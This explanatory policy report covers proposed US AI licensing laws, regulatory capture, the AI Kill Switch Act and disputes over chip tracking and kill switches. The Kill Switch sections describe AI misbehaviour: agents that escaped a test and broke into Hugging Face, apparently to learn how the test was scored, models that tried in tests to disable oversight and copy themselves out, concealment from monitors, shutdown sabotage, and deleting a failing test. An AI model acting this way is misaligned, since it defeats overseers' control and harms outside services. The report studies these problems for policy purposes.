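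The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Trahan introduced the original in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, seven weeks after the larger discussion draft it came from, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It would have licensed the organisations that check models, but not the models themselves. The Commerce Secretary would appoint an under secretary to make the rules and license these verifiers, and could suspend even a developer's internal use of a model. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier developers. The November revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of it, so SAFE is now the only proposal with a sponsor from each party.

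### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that an industry generally acquires regulation and has it designed and run for its own benefit. Companies want the state to give them subsidies, fix their prices or keep out competitors, and politicians want votes and money. A few companies with a great deal at stake will organise to get what they want, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against them. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where long railway journeys made trucks less of a threat to the railways.

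Stigler's theory makes it too easy to find capture, because nearly every regulation benefits somebody in the industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss use a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), under which regulation is captured when the industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. To show capture, an investigator must establish what the public interest required, that policy shifted from this towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately pursued the shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused it.

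Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which the industry gets favours but the public still benefits. Weak capture of AI licensing would be a reason to repair it, though critics often treat any sign of company influence as a reason to drop it.

### How a licensing body could come to serve the leaders

Capture can begin with licensing costs that don't depend on a company's size. Suppose testing, security and legal work for a licence cost $30 million a year. That is 0.3% of the budget of a company spending $10 billion on development, and 20% for one spending $150 million. The large company may complain about the expense but still benefit overall if it drives out a competitor.

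The regulator needs people who understand frontier models, most of whom have worked for the companies it regulates or could earn far more there. Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI before becoming head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move suggests misconduct. But officials who expect to work for a company later have a reason to avoid antagonizing it, and they may come to share its view of which risks are serious.

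Company practice also tends to become law. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks for managing severe risks in 2023, and CSIS now finds an emerging consensus that regulation should require developers to write and publish such frameworks. Companies may simply have had a good idea first, but existing developers already have the documents and staff the law would require, while a newcomer with a different approach to safety would have to describe it in those developers' terms.

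Privileged access may be worth more to a company than any of this. A software company chosen as a "trusted partner" under the June executive order could repair its products, or build new ones, weeks before its competitors see the model. It would then have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer and the officials who chose it. Just Security notes that within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach the agencies "proactively" for trusted-partner status.

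### Studies of AI companies' influence

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry influences American rules. Fifteen of the interviews mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine the control of information. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. Stigler, by contrast, described an industry demanding rules to keep others out. The interviews record experts' beliefs about influence, so they offer some evidence of industry action, the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test, but can't show that policy changed.

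In 2023, Time magazine obtained documents on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels. While Altman was publicly calling for regulation, the company had told European officials that GPT-3, its general-purpose model, was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. The text that the European Parliament later approved didn't treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the text. Industry also had more access to officials than other groups did. Of the 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

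In the United States, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 3,410 lobbyists working on AI in 2023, up from 1,552 a year earlier. OpenAI's federal lobbying budget rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Campaign groups soon raised far more. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, raised about $125 million in 2025, including large gifts from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York's legislature. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues report that Irwin expects far more AI money in the 2028 elections than in the midterms.

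Developers disagree about regulation and fund opposing campaigns, which makes it harder for them to capture a regulator together. Capture could still happen if one side wins, or if both sides share an interest that no well-funded group opposes.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill based on proposals it had promoted since June. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the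 result. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. The bill would also override some state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Hashim saw this as business interests winning out over safety. On a more sympathetic reading, the draft's high, specific threshold was meant to prevent a repeat of what had happened four months earlier, when the government took Anthropic's two best models offline over what the company considered a minor flaw. Both readings can be true, because a narrow trigger protects a developer from officials who abuse their power and also from officials who are right about a danger but can't yet prove that it is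 imminent.

Anthropic's draft bill meets one part of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture, deliberate action by the industry, but policy hasn't changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes after safety advocates objected to the text, which they could do only because somebody had leaked it.

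### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation is a popular model for AI licensing. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each aircraft design before airlines can fly it, offers a useful scheme for controlling the training and release of models. The FAA also had one of the best-documented failures of a licensing authority that depended on the company it licensed.

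The FAA can't check every component itself. Under a programme it created in 2005, it authorises manufacturers to run units in which their own employees approve designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a little over 40.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The first design could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, extended MCAS to low speeds and let it act repeatedly, all based on a single sensor. Key FAA engineers did not learn how much the system had changed. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid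 anything that might require extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. House committee investigators reported that in an internal Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents from the company's certification unit reported undue pressure.

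A faulty sensor set off the MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018, and 189 people died. The FAA then estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

Much of this fits the strict definition of capture. Manufacturers lobbied Congress for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in 2012 and again in October 2018, weeks before the first crash. But under the same system, no passenger died in an accident on a US airline between February 2009 and April 2018. In Carpenter and Moss's terms this was weak capture, because passengers were far safer with a compromised FAA than they would have been with none.

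An AI regulator would start from a worse position than the FAA, which had decades of experience, broad agreement on what makes an aircraft safe, and flight recorders that investigators could recover after a crash. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model is dangerous. However, none of the three proposals would let a developer's own employees approve its product on the government's behalf, as Boeing's employees did.

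Boeing enlarged MCAS after officials had formed their view of it, and a developer can likewise give an approved AI model more training, new tools or more computing time. The July version of FRONTIER counted later "substantial modification" towards a model's training total, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A licence would also need to specify which changes require a new safety test, including those that use almost no training compute.

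### Does discretion suit insiders?

J. Benton Heath, a legal scholar, argues in Just Security that the present informal system already favours the leading companies. In what Heath calls the "Chokepoint State", the Trump administration organises government around control of chokepoints, which it uses to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Heath argues that the June order fits this pattern because it directs agencies to design the framework for new models "with AI developers" and mentions no other group.

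On this account, large developers accept official discretion because they expect to influence it. They have borrowed and spent billions on AI and want protection from anything that would erode their position. A company with regular access to the White House, which smaller companies lack, may gain more from case-by-case decisions than from a statute that treats all companies alike. Heath doesn't think a statute would necessarily help, and expects that making the current process mandatory would lock in the insiders' advantage.

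Supporters of regulation reply that without licensing, the same companies are in charge anyway. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking Congress to let the government rather than companies set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits compulsory. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to. If OpenAI alone decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it controls that decision without having to capture a regulator.

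The reply is a strong argument against having no regulation, but it doesn't answer Heath, who accepts that some form of regulation always exists and asks who gains power from it. That depends on how much discretion the law leaves to officials. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. If that meant giving officials the same freedom to decide what satisfies them, insiders would keep their advantage, and it would be harder to undo. A statute with published tests would remove some of that advantage, because companies without political connections could also pass them.

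In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the fact that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Stigler, who argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, would probably have been more wary. Still, Schiff's main proposal was to place truly independent monitors inside AI companies, which a company seeking a harmless regulator would be unlikely to choose.

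### Remedies and their limits

**Exemptions for small developers** relieve them of the fixed cost of a licence. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supporters of the July FRONTIER Act said that tying its duties to large research budgets would spare smaller innovators. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put extra duties on developers whose AI spending over the previous 36 months passed certain levels. A compute threshold alone becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ in two years and fall just outside the rule. Tiers based on spending would catch a large company that trained such a model, but not a small one. Congress therefore has to choose between protecting newcomers and covering every dangerous model, and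 revisit that choice often.

**Independent funding** for verifiers matters more than the bills' supporters tend to admit. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praised FRONTIER in a statement published by Capitol Releases and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. But competition can also make verifiers worse if the companies they check choose them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that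 a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

The Gujarat experiment exposes a weakness in Anthropic's draft. A verifier whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still want the client to hire it again. Having the regulator assign verifiers and fund them through a levy on all developers would remove most of that incentive and cost the developers no more.

Published criteria let outsiders check whether the regulator treats similar models alike. They also let developers design models that only just meet them, as Nvidia designed chips to fall just under the export limits. A regulator could publish the dangers it tests for and the level of risk it accepts while keeping the exact test questions secret.

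**Separate testing bodies** would help if the licensing agency had other goals. All three AI proposals would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and split the two tasks between agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a California think tank, points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. More than one tester would be safer still, because one can act while another delays. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, two days before the FAA did. The three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, which would at least allow California or New York to act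 when the federal government doesn't.

Judicial review protects developers from an official with a grudge, and the First Amendment may require that review to be especially quick. American courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland's film censors had a short, fixed time either to allow a film or to go to court and prove that it was not protected speech. Whether the same applies to AI depends on whether a model counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement to get a government licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. A district court treated the software as speech, but the litigation produced no binding precedent.

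Mark and Scher expect the courts to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, and to accept a licensing system with proper procedures. They see slow rulemaking as the bigger obstacle. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech.

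A fixed deadline would have helped Anthropic in June, but it could also make the regulator easier to overwhelm. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that required pre-release testing is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. Suppose a law approves a model automatically if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days. If the regulator can test only two models a month and receives three, the third will be approved untested, and the companies that would benefit can lobby Congress to keep the regulator's budget small.

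## The AI Kill Switch Act: a shutdown power written into law

On July 23, 2026, six weeks after the Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's models offline, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off-switch for their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it in an emergency. Lieu argued that in June the government had improvised with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and had no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with global effects.

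### What companies would have to build

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give the Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 90 days to write rules for companies. The rules would require a company to have the technical ability to stop inference (the computation that produces a model's answers), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down altogether.

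Companies that serve their models over the internet can already do most of this, as Anthropic showed in June. But a developer that runs its models on leased machines may need help from the data centre's owner if a model has locked out its operators. The bill would put duties on that owner only if the owner also sells access to the model.

Lieu presents the bill as a source of graduated options, but the bill does not require most of them. The Secretary only has to "consider" requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. If the Secretary leaves these measures out, companies need to build only the four required abilities, each of which cuts off someone's access.

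### Which companies it covers

The bill applies to AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2.50 an hour, that is about 4,600 chips running for a year. The company must also offer the technology to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A software company that builds someone else's model into its own product could also qualify. Non-commercial services are exempt.

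The revenue test has a gap if "such technology" in the bill means a particular model rather than the whole Claude service. The bill is unclear on this point. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had no revenue in 2025. Under the narrower reading, a company would have no duties for its newest system until at least the following January, although new systems are the most likely to behave unexpectedly.

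The Secretary could settle it, because the bill requires CISA to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days and then every year. The agency must weigh the burden on small businesses, the national-security importance of a company's work, how the company makes model weights available, and any other factor the Secretary finds relevant. That flexibility would help the law keep up with the technology, but it would also let a Secretary change the definitions to exempt a favoured company or cover a critic. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would also write rules on which incidents count, but the clause on annual updates mentions only companies and technology.

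The bill would have little effect on models with openly published weights. It does not cover developers that only publish weights and sell no hosted access. A covered developer could shut down its own service, but not copies on other people's machines. In an August interview, Lieu based his case for urgency on "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

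### What counts as a covered incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
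- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses.

The Act sets a minimum size only for unintended harm. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the Act's definition doesn't require any risk. The definition lists serious examples, such as a system obtaining its own weights or changing its safety restrictions, but introduces them with "including", which suggests that the list is not exhaustive. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The main protection against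 a shutdown over something so minor is a requirement that the Secretary's order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

In another respect the trigger is narrow. Suppose government testers discover that a model on sale to the public can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. If nobody has used it that way and the model has hidden nothing, no covered incident has occurred and the Secretary cannot yet order a shutdown. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promised a power to stop models that pose an immediate danger, which would cover this case.

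Some supporters describe the Kill Switch Act as if it did the same. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which endorsed it, says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only where it sets out what the Secretary is to consider when writing the rules on technical abilities.

### An order, day by day

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither has to agree. If an order went out at noon on March 1, 2027, the rest of the procedure would run as follows:

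| Date | Step | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and records, and notifies users as far as practicable | In force |
| March 3, noon | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider | Stays in force |
| March 8 | The Secretary's answer is due if the company petitioned on March 3; silence counts as refusal | Stays in force unless the Secretary agrees to change it |
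| April 30 | Last day to seek review in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Stays in force unless the court or the Secretary suspends it |
| No deadline | The Secretary reports to Congress, and the court rules | No expiry date |

CISA must also verify that the company has obeyed, by inspecting its premises if necessary. After giving notice and a chance for a hearing, the Secretary can fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defies an order (up to $1.2 billion over sixty days) and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

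Even a fine of $20 million a day might not deter the largest developers. That comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from a system would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay for refusing. A lawsuit is probably the stronger threat, because the Secretary can ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, and executives who disobey it risk being held in contempt.

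This is a better procedure than Anthropic had in June. The company would get an answer within a week and a clear route to court, which export-control law lacks. Users would learn of the order, and Congress would learn which incident prompted it. But the first appeal goes to the official who gave the order, and that official can reject the appeal by doing nothing. The D.C. Circuit would have no deadline to rule, and a company losing $20 million a day might settle long before it did.

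### How a Secretary could use it as leverage

Congress has put time limits on some other emergency powers. Under the Federal Power Act, an emergency order to run a power plant in conflict with environmental law expires after 90 days unless the Energy Department renews it. In 2025 the department repeatedly renewed an order to keep a Michigan coal plant open, but each renewal made officials restate their reasons and gave opponents a new order to challenge. The Kill Switch Act has no such limit and does not specify what a company must fix to get its service back. A Secretary could therefore keep a valid order in place while asking for something unrelated to safety.

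The bill also sets no limit on how old an incident can be when the Secretary issues an order over it. Companies must report covered incidents within 15 days of learning of them, and each report amounts to an admission that the trigger for an order has been met. The Secretary could keep these reports and act on one months later. The company could argue that an old incident lacked "immediacy", but only after its service had been shut off. That risk gives companies a reason to interpret "unintended goal" as narrowly as they can, which would undermine the reporting system.

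Homeland Security also has its own interests, since it runs immigration enforcement as well as CISA. A future Secretary might want an AI company to drop its restrictions on surveillance, as the Pentagon did in February, and could offer to lift a shutdown order if the company agreed. An order could also target individual accounts, because companies must be able to suspend any account the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or merely of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. After a real incident, a Secretary could try to have the account of a newspaper or a campaign group suspended. The proportionality requirement should rule this out, but the bill gives the owner of a suspended account no right to petition or appeal.

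### The Hugging Face break-in

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed the incident that made it urgent. Agents running on OpenAI models, including one the company had not released, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They roamed the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

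OpenAI said the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation" that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill may not apply to such a case, because covered incidents must happen outside structured testing and the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

The Secretary could reasonably argue that the testing exemption does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined, so OpenAI could argue that the evaluation remained a structured test even after it went wrong. The unreleased model is a harder problem for the Secretary because it had no customers or revenue. The Secretary would have to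 rely on the released model that took part, or treat OpenAI's models as a single technology.

Even if the law had applied, it might not have changed much. OpenAI presumably could have stopped its agents at any time, since they ran on computers it controlled, but for four days it didn't. Under the bill it would then have had 15 days to tell the government. A requirement to monitor agents during tests would address that four-day delay more directly than a requirement to be able to switch them off. Congress could easily narrow the exemption by limiting it to conduct that stays inside the test environment and harms no outsider. It could also extend the bill to systems that companies use only internally.

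### The June order against Anthropic

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the problems with Anthropic's models. The bill's text fits the Anthropic case even less well than the break-in. Commerce's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Nobody reported deaths or large losses. Fable 5 had not hidden anything from its monitors or resisted a shutdown. It had done what Amazon's researchers asked while they were testing it.

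A government lawyer might argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Almost every successful jailbreak outside a test would then be a loss of control, and the Secretary could act against any developer at nearly any time. Under the more natural reading, the Act would not have authorised the June order.

The Act would not have prevented the June order either. It amends the Homeland Security Act and leaves export controls alone, so Commerce could still send the same letter. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein's complaint about the order was that the government had enormous power over frontier AI without a coherent legal framework for using it. The Act would supply a framework for one department but leave Commerce's power unchanged, so AI companies would have to satisfy both.

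### Arguments for and against

Supporters' arguments are strongest for requiring companies to build a switch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to a car's brakes and expects customers to trust systems that have one. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the office describes it, the question was about companies' ability to stop a model, so the result shows little about whether voters want a cabinet secretary to decide when to stop one.

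Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, supports the bill partly because advanced models have tried, in controlled tests, to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. These results are good evidence for having a switch, but the bill exempts testing, so companies would not have to report such behaviour and the Secretary could not act on it.

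Critics doubt that a switch would work when needed. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out its controllers, and calls this good science fiction but bad policy. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes concerns that models may learn to bypass a switch, and that the plan still relies on profit-seeking companies cooperating. These are reasons to put the switch where the model cannot access it and to test it regularly, but the bill does not expressly require either. CISA's voluntary shutdown standards would be due three months after its binding rules.

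In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. H.R. 9917 does name the official, but it is weak on when a shutdown would be justified.

Disruption to customers may be the most practical objection. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent cases could lose access to it mid-shift. The bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but does not repeat this instruction in the clause on emergency orders. Requiring companies to keep an earlier version of a model ready would reduce the harm, unless that version had the same fault.

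### Kennedy's bill and the lame-duck session

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried a quicker route in September by seeking unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked the Senate to advance the AI Emergency Button Act this way, and that the bill would have required companies to build an emergency shutdown button for superintelligent models.

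Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected on September 16 that it would be "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day without hearing from the people in it (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). Kennedy said there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for doing anything. The day before, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that senators of both parties expected no AI bill to move, although Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had just called for the industry to slow down.

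Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. He wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the newly elected members take their seats in January. If that fails, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be better placed to push it then, because his party is about to control the House and House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on November 18. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which could require companies to report some of the behaviour that the Kill Switch Act exempts.

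## The dispute over tracking chips and kill switches in Nvidia hardware

The AI Kill Switch Act would rely on companies to switch off their own systems. A switch inside the chip could stop a company that refused, and Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. No law requires Nvidia to build such a switch, and the company denies having done so. The dispute began because members of Congress wanted to find smuggled chips, but within three months it was about whether Washington could turn chips off.

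### From locating chips to disabling them

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version a week later, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that export-controlled AI chips have a way to verify their location. Cotton argued in his press release, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, that better security would let the United States keep expanding foreign access to its technology.

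The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) also directed the Commerce and Defense departments to study further mechanisms, which Commerce could later make compulsory. The study would include ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, and a kill switch is one such way. A news report reposted on Slashdot as *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches. That was a fair reading, although the bill didn't require any.

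Others had openly asked for more. That same month Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, proposed that chips should not start up without a valid licence. CNAS (2024) had recommended operating licences for data-centre chips, partly to deal with owners who had obtained the chips in breach of an export agreement. rebuilding.tech's 2025 policy brief *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* combined location checks with rules limiting what a chip could do in restricted regions.

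On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor" risks. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal protections. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

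On August 5, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber was reassuring Beijing that the chips had no kill switch and telling Congress not to require one.

### Three functions with different risks

By then the participants were using "tracking" and "kill switch" almost interchangeably, though a chip can report its location without being able to shut itself down. A chip can also shut itself down automatically in a prohibited location without letting anyone disable it remotely.

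| Function | What the chip does | Who decides that it stops | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a location | Answers signals so that others can work out where it is | Nobody: it keeps running | Officials may investigate a lawful owner |
| Geofencing | Stops outside an approved area | Whoever set the area in advance | A lawful chip may stop |
| Remote switch | Stops on command, or when its operating licence runs out | Whoever holds the key, at any time | A chip that needs licences stops when the current one ends |

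Only a remote switch gives its holder much leverage over chips already sold. If tracking shows that a chip is in Shenzhen, officials can investigate the dealer and refuse the next shipment, but they can't stop the chip from working. Tracking could even let Washington narrow its export controls by refusing one dealer in Malaysia instead of restricting the whole country.

Supporters of the Act say it concerns only location. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, quoting a clause that bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause is weaker than a prohibition. It would stop officials from using this Act to demand a switch, but it would not stop Nvidia from building one voluntarily or Congress from ordering one later. Commerce could perhaps still make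 a switch a condition of an export licence under its existing powers.

A location system would also provide some of the parts of a kill switch. Each chip would need a secret key to identify itself and a way to exchange messages with an outside server. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 also lets Commerce keep a record of every exported advanced chip's location and user. This record would give Washington a view of other countries' business similar to the one it got from SWIFT's records. Rehman would make the record compulsory because it could help verify a future AI treaty.

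### How signal delay shows where a chip is

Ping-based location verification measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a buyer claims its chips are in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply in 2 milliseconds. The signal travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

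A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the reply time therefore sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location. If a server in Singapore waits 30 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be across the street on a congested network. Even a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not settle whether the chip was in Vietnam, because the Chinese border is less than 200 kilometres away.

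The server must also verify that the reply came from the right chip. Otherwise a smuggler could send the chip to Shenzhen and leave another computer in Singapore to reply. The server therefore sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key. The key is in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Anyone who extracted the key could copy it to the computer in Singapore and defeat the scheme.

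### CSET's assessment of the methods

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, published a detailed assessment of location verification in 2026. In an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said they compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation using satellites, the layout of computer networks, or pings. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

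They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings, so the ranking doesn't depend much on guesses about prices or the amount of smuggling. It could still change if smugglers learned to fake the replies, because a reliable way of doing so might hide every chip of the same model, whereas fooling an inspector hides only one warehouse.

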